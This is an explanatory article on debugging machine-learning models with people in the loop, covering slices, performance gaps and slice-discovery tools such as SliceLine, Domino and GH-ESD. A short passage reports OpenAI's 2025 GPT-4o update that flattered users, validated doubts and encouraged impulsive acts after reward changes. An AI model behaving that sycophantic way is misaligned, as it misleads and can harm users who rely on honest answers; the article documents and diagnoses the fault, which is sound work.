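# Debugging machine-learning models with people in the loop, and why simple explanations are used

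## What it means to debug a learned model

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. To make software that tells birds from dogs, developers collect labelled photographs instead of writing rules about beaks and fur. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match most of the labels. Debugging such a model means finding where its behaviour is wrong, working out why, and changing it. People do much of this from summaries, such as a page of similar errors, a sentence that describes a pattern, or a list of the words a spam filter weighs most heavily. They need summaries because a model can make thousands of errors and contain billions of parameters, too many for anyone to read through.

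In ordinary software, a bug is in particular lines of code, and a developer can find them by tracing backward from the wrong output. Machine-learning systems have bugs of this kind too. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, infrastructure bugs alone degraded the answers of the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025. AI agents can now repair many such faults. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in working machine-learning code, and the best solve rate among 14 models ran from 95% on the easiest tier down to 9% on the hardest. Tracing backward fails when the fault is learned. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, imagine a developer whose classifier, a model that assigns labels, mistakes a small car for an animal. The prediction comes from the formula $h(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta^T x})$,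 where $x$ is the image as a list of numbers and $\theta$ is the list of learned weights. The output depends on all the weights, and the weights depend on all the training examples, so tracing backward leads to the whole dataset. The cause is that all five cars in the training set are labeled "animal". Changing one label makes no difference to the classifier, so the developer has to change several together to affect the error.

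### What counts as a bug

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "bug" in a learned model. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language-processing models, cites one paper that reserves the word for implementation errors and another that applies it to especially damaging or inexplicable test errors. The survey adopts the definition from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), in which a bug is "contamination in the learning and/or prediction pipeline" that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. The contamination can come from the training data, the parameters (if trained weights are accidentally reset, for example), or inputs at the time of use that differ from those in training.

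Bad labels are the clearest case. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures in a birds-versus-dogs task, the model still scored 88% on test pictures, compared with 94% for the same kind of model trained on clean labels. That six-point drop is easy to miss without the clean-label model for comparison.

A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, can be harder to notice. It is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues deliberately created one by placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animals. The training algorithm had worked as intended, since the background was an excellent predictor of the label.

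The word "contamination" fits missing data less well. Every example in a training set may be genuine and correctly labelled, but if almost none show stop signs in snow, the model may miss snowy stop signs. It still makes sense to count this as a bug. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni include small training sets among their sources of bugs, because a model with little to learn from tends to pick up accidental correlations.

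Large language models can also go wrong because of the reward signals that developers use to score answers during training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so an engineer reviewing them separately could have missed the problem.

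### Slices and the performance gap

The symptom developers can most easily measure is low accuracy on a slice, which is a subset of the data whose members share a property a person can name, such as stop signs in snow. Researchers call such a property a concept when a model detects or uses it. Examples include "snow", "beak" and "beach". A hypothesis is a statement in words of where or why the model fails, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", that someone can test on new data.

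Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the test a formula. Let $D$ be all the data under study, $\Phi$ the slice, and $f$ the model. The performance gap is the accuracy on everything minus the accuracy on the slice:

$$\text{Gap}(f,\Phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} 1(f(x)=y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi} 1(f(x)=y)$$

The term $1(f(x)=y)$ equals 1 when the model's output matches the true label and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts correct answers. The hypothesis that the model underperforms on $\Phi$ is correct if the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$, for example 0.2.

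Suppose a developer has 200 photographs of stop signs and the model finds the sign in 140 of them, an accuracy of 70%. Thirty of the photographs show snow, and the model finds the sign in 10 of those, or 33%. The gap is 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37, well over the threshold. Suppose also that 100 of the 200 photographs show a cloudy sky, and the model finds the sign in 70 of those. Of the model's 60 misses, 30 show clouds and 20 show snow, so someone looking through the misses would probably notice the clouds first. But the gap for cloudy skies is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, because clouds are as common among the misses as in the full set of photographs.

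With only thirty photographs, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to a little over 0.5. The threshold for an acceptable gap is also a choice that depends on the use. A gap of 0.05 might be tolerable in a photo album but unacceptable in a car.

### The debugging loop

Debugging a learned model usually means going round a loop, with a person contributing something at every step.

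1. Collect failures. Developers gather cases where the model went wrong, from a labelled test set, from user complaints or from their own use of it. Somebody has to decide what counts as wrong, which is easy for a missed stop sign and much less so for a tone of voice.
2. Summarise them. A failure summary is anything that condenses many model errors for a person to inspect: a group of examples, a rule, a sentence or a ranked list of issues. Slice discovery algorithms can do the grouping, generally by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent images or texts so that similar items lie close together. The person looks for what the members share.
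3. State a hypothesis. The person puts the pattern into words precise enough that somebody else could find new examples of it.
4. Test the hypothesis on a holdout set, which consists of examples kept apart while the hypothesis is formed and used only to test it. Here the person checks which of the new examples really fit the description.
5. Repair the model, for instance by collecting data, correcting labels or changing the training. The person says which signals the model may use and which it should lose.
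6. Test again, on the slice and on everything else, and decide whether a gain in one place is worth a loss in another.

The holdout set is necessary because the examples in a failure summary are a biased sample, included only because the model got them wrong. The model's accuracy on any twenty errors drawn at random is zero, and a patient reader can find something that several of them have in common. Johnson and colleagues therefore measured the model's accuracy on a new sample of images that matched each description. A company that believes its detector fails in snow might send cars to snowy regions for more photographs, or delay the product there. If the belief is false, the company wastes that effort, and the attempted repair may even make the model worse for other groups.

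The hardest human contribution to replace is judging which signals are legitimate, because shortcuts and genuine signals both predict the label in the training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of 20Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that researchers use to train topic classifiers. Some punctuation marks appear more often in one newsgroup because of its writers' habits, and classifiers learn to use them. A person who knows that the task is to recognise topics can see that this pattern won't hold elsewhere. The same punctuation would be good evidence if the task were to identify the author. The judgement depends on what the model is for, and often on expertise that its developers lack, which is why the survey suggests asking doctors to give feedback on a model that sorts medical records.

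OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes nearly the whole debugging loop for a real fault. ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a check of its verbal tics found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Some months later, staff found the source with a summary that broke the mentions down by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

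The hypothesis was that training for the Nerdy style had accidentally rewarded creature words. OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This is good evidence, though OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been a cleaner test. The habit was also more widespread than the slice had suggested, since mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt.

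OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. Someone also had to decide which words were part of the problem, and classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics but found most uses of "frog" legitimate.

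OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its 2025 update at the first step. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update on the basis of the good results. It began to withdraw the update within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

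### Where the approach comes from

The idea that a person might debug a learned model by correcting its explanations goes back to *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010). The paper concerns software, such as spam filters, that learns from one user's data. The resulting model has no source code for the user to read, and the specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot repair every user's copy. Only the user can judge whether the model is right. So the program shows the user which words led to its decision, and the user marks the words it should have used instead.

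The results were mixed from the start. Seventy-four people with no background in machine learning tried to correct a program that labelled passages of interview transcripts, each using two of the interface's four versions. One version also showed the program's confidence and how often it predicted each label. People using it improved the program's accuracy score by 18% on average over a baseline that used only their corrected labels. Individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. The other three versions brought no significant change, and many of the corrections made the program worse.

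In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out principles for explaining a model to users and letting them correct it. Explanations should be sound (true of the model) and complete (leaving out nothing important), but should not overwhelm the reader. The last two requirements conflict when the model is large, because a complete explanation is bound to overwhelm. Corrections should be easy to make and reverse, the system should always act on them, and users should see what each one changed.

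In the accompanying experiment, 77 people had half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball, starting from ten labelled messages. Those who could see and edit the program's reasons scored 52% higher on a test of how it worked than those who could only label messages. Their classifiers were also better, with an average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed items and false alarms) of 0.85 against 0.77. That comparison limited the classifiers to a small set of words. When the researchers let them use every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers did better, scoring 0.94 against 0.87, because that group had labelled 182 messages on average and the other group 47. Explanations saved effort when labelled examples were scarce, but labelling many messages worked better when labels were easy to get.

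In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed 15 studies of this kind and described a common framework of three steps: show people explanations of the model, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model. In one study, crowdworkers looked at ten predictions from a 20Newsgroups classifier, with each word scored by how much it had mattered, and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model generalised better after every round. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also warn that fixes to individual predictions can together make a model worse overall, which is why it needs to be tested again on everything.

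This framework has no separate step for stating and checking a hypothesis before the repair. That step comes from the work on slices, which starts from a failure summary, a condensed account of where the model errs. An explanation instead describes what the model relies on, either for one prediction, as with the word scores, or for the model as a whole. Each can miss problems that the other catches. If every bird in the test set also appears against a sky, the classifier that learned backgrounds will make few errors to summarise, but an explanation could still reveal that it relies on the sky. For the snowy stop signs, the errors show where the detector fails, but not whether snow is covering the signs or the training set had too few snowy signs.

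## Grouping failures into patterns a person can inspect

A detector that has made 3,000 errors may be failing for only a few reasons, and grouping the errors can reveal those reasons. A group is worth showing to a person if the model does unusually badly on it, if it is large enough to matter, and if its members fit one description, which researchers call coherence. These aims conflict. The set of all errors has zero accuracy but little coherence. A group such as "stop signs in snow at dusk, partly behind a bus" is coherent but may contain only two photographs.

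### Reading a random sample of errors

The simplest procedure needs only a list of errors with their correct labels. The developer draws 50 or 100 of them at random, writes a short note on each, sorts the notes into piles and counts the notes in each pile. This gives a list of candidate patterns and a rough share of the errors for each. The draw has to be random because the first hundred errors in a file may all come from one camera or one afternoon. Reading some correct answers as well helps guard against false leads like the cloudy skies in the stop-sign photographs.

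A small sample of failures can easily miss a rare pattern. If a pattern accounts for 5% of the errors and the developer needs to see three examples to notice it, a sample of 50 errors has a 46% chance of containing enough examples, and a sample of 100 has an 88% chance. Much of the reading is also wasted because, as Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, many failures are random, one-off errors.

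Still, a person can notice things that nobody thought to record. One practitioner whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed had built a hand tracker and found that it tended to fail when a hand was at the edge of the screen. The practitioner traced the problem to training data where most hands were in the middle of the picture.

### Searching combinations of known attributes

When the data are in a table, with columns such as age, country and occupation, software can group the failures by trying out different column values. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that takes a model and labelled examples and returns a short ranked list of rules such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Each rule describes what the rows in its group share. If the software clustered similar rows instead, someone would have to read them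 to work that out, because they can still differ in most columns.

Slice Finder works as follows.

1. It cuts numeric columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29, so that slices don't become tiny.
2. It starts with rules that have one condition and moves on to longer ones.
3. For each rule, it compares the model's average loss on the slice $S$ with its average loss on all the other examples, $S'$. The loss is a number that grows as the model's predicted probabilities get further from the true labels.
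4. It keeps the rule if a t-test finds that the difference is unlikely to be chance and if the difference is also large enough to matter.
5. It ranks the rules it has kept, putting those with the fewest conditions first, then the largest slices, then the largest differences.

The measure of size in step 4 is the effect size

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\times\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

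where $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The tool needs this as well as the t-test because in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its loss was 0.35 on all 30,000 people, 0.41 on the 20,000 men and 0.56 on the 400 people with doctorates. The effect sizes were 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates, both small by the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.5 is medium. A developer who set the effect-size threshold at 0.3 would see the group with doctorates but not the much larger group of men. A high loss also doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because income may be harder to predict for some groups.

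Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one, and a search may cover thousands of slices. Slice Finder therefore works with a limited allowance for false alarms. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores some.

Slice Finder never lists a rule if a shorter version of it already qualifies. Once "snow" is on the list, "snow at night" can't appear, even if the model misses every sign there. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this may hide the most interesting slices. Their tool, SliceLine, ranks all slices by a single score:

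$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the average error on the slice, $\bar e$ is the average error on all $n$ examples, and $|S|$ is the number of examples in the slice. The score rises with the slice's average error and its size, and the user sets the weight given to each with $\alpha$.

That choice has a large effect on what the developer sees. In the stop-sign example, the model missed 20 of the 30 snowy photographs and 60 of all 200, so its error rate in snow is 2.22 times its overall rate. The full set is 6.67 times as large as the slice. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the score is 0.95 × 1.22 − 0.05 × 5.67 = 0.88. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the score is −0.16, and SliceLine would not report the slice because it reports only slices that score above zero. At $\alpha = 0.5$ no slice can score above zero, because it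 would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset. The default minimum slice size is 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so it would exclude the 30 snowy photographs at any $\alpha$.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but SliceLine can skip most of them. Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the slice and lower its total error. If "snow" has too few examples, so does every narrower rule that includes snow. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the scores of narrower rules, and SliceLine skips them when that limit is too low. SliceLine is therefore guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, unlike Slice Finder.

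SliceLine does not correct for the number of slices it tests. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because slices have a minimum size and a person inspects the results. Inspection seems to offer little protection, since a slice like "women aged 30 to 39 in Ohio" is equally easy to understand whether the model's higher error on it is real or due to chance. Testing the slices on a holdout set is safer.

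Photographs and free text don't come with columns of attributes, so someone has to create those columns. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) run SliceLine's search on attributes of images, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. Chen, Zhao and Xu's *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of tags in a similar way. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use a language model to label every example by a criterion the user states. This lets a developer add a column for "is it snowing?" in an afternoon, but the developer must already suspect that snow is a problem.

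### Clustering embeddings

Clustering needs only embeddings, not attributes, and can find groups that nobody suspected. But ordinary clustering is poor for debugging because it ignores the model's errors. It might put all the snowy photographs in one group, whether or not the model found the sign in them.

Domino, an algorithm that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Domino*, clusters by appearance and by error together. It takes the embeddings from a model such as CLIP, which maps both images and text into one space so that a picture of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". It then looks for groups $S_j$ that make this sum as large as possible:

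$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. $P(z_i\mid S_j)$ is high when the members of a group look alike, and the two terms with the exponent $\gamma$ are high when the members share a true label and a prediction. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary clustering, while a very high $\gamma$ can produce groups whose members share only a mistake. Domino then searches a large set of phrases for those closest to the centre of each group, and shows the person the images and phrases.

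Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 known slices in natural images, medical images and medical time series. It accurately identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. Because it missed most of the slices, a developer who runs Domino and finds no failure patterns can't conclude that the model has none.

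PlaneSpot, a related algorithm, takes embeddings from inside the model under test and compresses them to two dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in its prediction as another coordinate and fits a mixture of clusters to the result. The person gets groups of images without captions and has to work out what the images in each group share, which is difficult. When Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, many of the descriptions were wrong on new images.

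*AttributionScanner* (2024) notes that Domino's captions can become less meaningful when the data differ a lot from what the image-and-text model has learned. CLIP, for example, was trained on many internet images of cats, but presumably on far fewer of cracked turbine blades.

### Separating correct answers from errors

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues fit a flat boundary for each class between the images that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A flat boundary is simpler than a cluster and can represent only simple patterns, so the result is easier to describe. In their running example, a model sorts photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". They trained it on data with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The model learned to use gender as a shortcut.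 Its accuracy was about 90% on old men and 92% on young women, but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men.

The tool for fitting the boundary is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Each image from a holdout set becomes a point $x_i$ in CLIP's space, with a mark $c_i$ of +1 if the model classified it correctly and −1 if it did not. The SVM chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to solve

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-c_i(w^\top x_i+b)\bigr)$$

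Making $\lVert w\rVert^2$ small widens the margin around the boundary. The sum penalizes points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and $C$ sets the weight of this penalty. Once the SVM is trained, $h(x)=w^\top x+b$ is large and positive for images that resemble those the model gets right, and large and negative for images that resemble its errors. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving in the opposite direction to $w$, called the failure direction, leads to harder images.

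To show a person what the direction means, the developer can sort the images by $h$ and look at the two ends. For the class "old", the images at the hard end were all of women and those at the easy end were all of men.

The same SVM can also rank captions, because CLIP places text in the same space. Let $r$ be the embedding of a reference caption that fits every member of the class, such as "a photo of a person", and let $c$ be the embedding of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The caption's direction is

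$$\hat c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

Subtracting $r$ removes what the two captions have in common and leaves roughly the part about the moustache. Dividing by the length of the difference puts all captions on the same scale, so a caption can't score well just by being far from the reference. The caption with the most negative $h(\hat c)$ best describes the failures.

The SVM will return a direction for any class, even one whose errors have nothing in common, so the developer needs to know how strong the pattern is. Jain and colleagues measure this with cross-validation. They train the SVM on half of the examples, test whether it can predict the model's errors on the other half, and then swap the halves. The score averages the SVM's accuracy on the model's correct answers and on its errors, so an SVM that always guesses "correct" scores 50%. The score rose as they strengthened the link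 between age and gender in the training data. A low score doesn't rule out patterns in the errors, because a class may have several unrelated failures that the method's single boundary can't separate.

In the test on faces, old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely errors. The SVM picked out these groups more consistently than either Domino or a list of the images on which the model was least confident.

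A second test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 superclasses, each containing five kinds of thing. Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images of one kind per superclass, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals. Their method ranked the caption for that kind first in 80% of the superclasses and in the top two in 95%. Guessing would have put it first 20% of the time. But the list of candidate captions always included the right answer, and the kinds they chose were those on which a model already did worst.

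The method also found patterns that nobody had planted. A model trained on a small part of CIFAR-10, a similar collection, had trouble with white cats on grass. In a set of chest X-rays from patients without fluid around the lungs, front-to-back views made up 38% of the images but 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. The usual back-to-front view requires a patient who can stand, so the model may have learned to treat the patient's position as a sign of illness.

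#### Using the direction to repair the model

Jain and colleagues then used the failure direction to choose new training data. For each CIFAR-100 superclass, they took the 100 images furthest towards the hard end from a pool the model had not seen, added them to the training set and retrained. Accuracy on the kinds with too few training images improved more than when they chose images at random or chose those the model was least confident about. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%. Adding 100 random images per superclass instead raised it to 71.2%, so most of the overall gain came from having more data.

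With no new images available, the researchers doubled the weight of the training faces that the SVM flagged. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points on young men, to 59.0%, and by nearly three on old women, to 56.8%, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Doubling the weight of every young man and old woman, using the true gender labels, raised accuracy only slightly more, to 60.0% and 56.9%. The SVM had therefore found the right faces, but doubling their weight was too weak a remedy for a gap of more than 30 points.

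They also fed the captions of hard groups to an image generator and trained on the synthetic pictures. This helped on the hard images more than generic synthetic pictures did, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

A single direction per class is easy to inspect but doesn't help when a class fails in several ways. Domino can return several groups for one class. On the face images, it returned some oddly specific captions, such as "a photo of carole lombard", while the SVM's captions mentioned women with oval faces or brown hair. The comparison isn't quite fair to Domino, since Jain and colleagues built their candidate captions from the dataset's own list of facial attributes.

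### Grouping errors by the concepts a model uses

Captions from CLIP describe the images in a group, but the model under test may have failed for some other reason. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A developer can change one concept by hand and see how the label changes.

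CB-SLICE takes the errors from a holdout set and finds the concepts that, if altered, would most change the model's output. It clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, favouring groups with the same concept mistakes. It then names each group after the concepts that most determine which examples belong to it, and marks whether the model predicted each concept correctly. Finally, it ranks the groups so that a person first sees the larger ones whose examples the model represents similarly and gives the same wrong label.

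Those marks distinguish two kinds of failure that need different repairs. In a task on land birds and water birds, one group consisted of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the wrong size led to the wrong label. Backgrounds alone would not have explained the group, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Fixing these errors requires a better detector of size. In other groups, the model got every important concept right and still chose the wrong label, usually because the combination of concepts, such as a blond man without a big nose, was rare in training. More pictures of the rare combination should help in those cases.

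Researchers often compare methods using Precision@10. They take a known slice, find the discovered group that best matches it, and measure what fraction of that group's ten most typical members belong to the slice. On the bird task, CB-SLICE scored 0.83 and Domino scored 0.62 with the same concept bottleneck model. On pairs of handwritten digits, the scores were 1.00 and 0.41, and on cats and dogs they were closer, at 0.91 and 0.86. The concept lists helped CB-SLICE because they included the attributes behind the planted failures, such as the background of the bird pictures and the red tint of some digits. CB-SLICE also requires training a concept bottleneck model. If the product runs on an ordinary network, the developer is inspecting a substitute model, which may fail for different reasons.

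### Starting from a sentence

These methods all treat an image as a single item that the model gets right or wrong. But an object detector may find nine cars in a street scene and miss the tenth, and what matters may be a relation between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden behind a person. For such cases, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order: it generates descriptions first, then tests whether the errors fit them.

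A language model lists likely difficulties from a short summary of the task, then adds others based on captions of sample regions from the images. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each description. If a description matches a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises, so the software keeps only descriptions that show this trend. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the error rate rose and fell without a pattern. The test is lenient because it accepts the steepest trend in any stretch of the score ranking, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects. But a stricter test based on rank correlation worked about equally well, which makes it less likely that the results depend on chance trends.

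Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts define 42 slices from the errors of real detection and segmentation models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, the next-best method. The length of the output may matter more to a person who has to read it. GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, of which 74% were relevant to a real slice, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance and had also written GH-ESD's descriptions, so the relevance figures may be biased towards GH-ESD. The benchmark also excludes the many stray errors that real detectors make, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's output with the right answer wherever an object belonged to no slice.

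The description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" led to a successful repair. Retraining a detector on all the bicycle images raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that fit the description raised it to 33.6. The experiment did not include a comparison that gave extra weight to images chosen by another method, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from this particular description.

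Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same algorithm on the same pictures. On the bird task, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a perfect Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72. This is probably because Konforti and colleagues searched for failures in data with the same lopsided mix of backgrounds as the training set, and a developer's own data will usually be lopsided too. The standard holdout set for this task contains many more birds on the "wrong" background, which makes the pattern much easier to find.

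### Asking people what went wrong

People who use a model see failures that are missing from its test set, and they can describe what was unusual about them. Cabrera and colleagues call these descriptions failure reports. They built a tool called Deblinder to help developers read the reports in bulk, and tried it on a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses.

The model was over 99% accurate. Cabrera and colleagues showed crowdworkers its errors three at a time, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 reports. Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and lays them out on a map, with similar phrases close together and common ones in larger type, so "rims" appears near "frames". A developer clicks on a phrase to read the reports behind it, writes down a hypothesis and collects supporting cases. The developer can then test the hypothesis by running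 the model on new photographs found online or on edited ones, for instance with the frames darkened.

The tests are necessary because a crowdworker's explanation is only a guess and the error reports leave out the cases the model gets right.

Ten practitioners tried the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Seven hypothesized that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suspected tinted lenses, and four suspected that something was covering the eyes. This agreement shows that the tool helps people find what the reports have in common. It is weaker evidence about the model, because all ten read the same 163 reports. Three practitioners were unsure how specific to be, for example whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face".

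Cabrera and colleagues then collected 673 new photographs, many showing clear glasses or covered faces, and retrained the model on them. For almost every training set size, it outperformed a model retrained on 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses, although the benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

These reports work only if the people who write them can understand the input and recognise a wrong output. That rules out most financial data and raw sensor signals, but not X-rays, if radiologists write the reports. For tasks with many ways to be wrong, it is better to ask how the model failed than why. For a model that captioned animal photographs, such reports revealed that it tended to describe dogs as having frisbees when they were only standing there.

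A developer who has found one telling error can look for similar ones by asking people yes-or-no questions, which are quicker to answer than a written report is to write. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because the model treats cold places as northern. The paper's software proposes other examples that might belong to the same slice, or group of related errors. A person confirms or rejects each one, and a small classifier learns from the answers. The method works best when it asks about the examples whose classification is least certain.

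They tested the approach on online comments, using existing slice labels in place of a live annotator. For a slice of comments that readers had marked "disagree", a classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. Accuracy can be misleading here, because a classifier that always answers "no" also scores well when few comments belong to the slice. The number of labels needed also varied a great deal between slices. A few hundred were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. With a simpler classifier, results for "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than a thousand labels.

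If nobody has labelled the data, the developer doesn't know which outputs are errors. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses which examples annotators should label next. It selects some from unexplored areas, where a new pattern may turn up, and others near known errors, where a few more labels could confirm a pattern.

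### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends mainly on what the developer already has.

| Procedure | What it needs | What the person gets | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Errors with correct labels | Own notes and rough counts | Hours of reading; misses rare patterns |
| Slice Finder, SliceLine | Labels and a table of attributes | Ranked rules | Blind to anything without a column |
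| Domino, PlaneSpot | Labels and embeddings | Groups of examples; captions from Domino | Groups may have no clear meaning |
| Failure direction | Labels and embeddings shared by images and text | Sorted images, captions and a strength score | One pattern per class |
| CB-SLICE | Labels, concept labels and a concept bottleneck model | Groups with the concepts behind them | Training a special model |
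| GH-ESD | Labelled objects and a vision-language model | Tested sentences | A model query for every object and description |
| Deblinder | People who can judge the output | A map of written reports | Collecting reports; explanations are guesses |
| Active Slice Discovery | Labels and a few confirmed members of a slice | A classifier that finds more members | Hundreds of yes-or-no answers, or more |

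For tabular data, SliceLine is a sensible default. It is available as a free Python library, also called Sliceline, which needs only the data and a list of the model's errors. Slice Finder's controls on false alarms help when the developer has no spare data for a holdout test.

For photographs without attributes, the failure direction is an easy place to start, because fitting an SVM to existing embeddings takes little computing and the cross-validation score gives some warning when there is no simple pattern. Domino makes more sense when the model seems to fail on a class in several ways. Both depend on embeddings that capture the relevant differences, so specialised images may need an embedding model from the same field. GH-ESD suits object detection, but checking a hundred descriptions against 10,000 objects takes a million queries. Failure reports can be cheap to collect. Cabrera and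 colleagues paid $1 for three, which comes to about $55 in wages for their 163 reports. For long conversations with a language model, where one transcript may contain several faults, developers increasingly have another language model write the summaries.

Reading fifty random errors is worth the time before using any tool, because some will be correct answers with wrong labels, and a clustering algorithm will group those just as it groups real failures.

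## Summarising the failures of language models and agents

Failures of language models are often harder to recognise than a missed stop sign, and the outputs take longer to read. If a support chatbot leaves out a step when explaining how to install a server, whether that is a failure depends on what the user needed. There may be many good answers and no reference answer to compare it with. Failures in yes-or-no tasks can also be hard to judge. For example, a moderation filter for a student forum has to follow that forum's idea of fair criticism, which its owners may never have written down.

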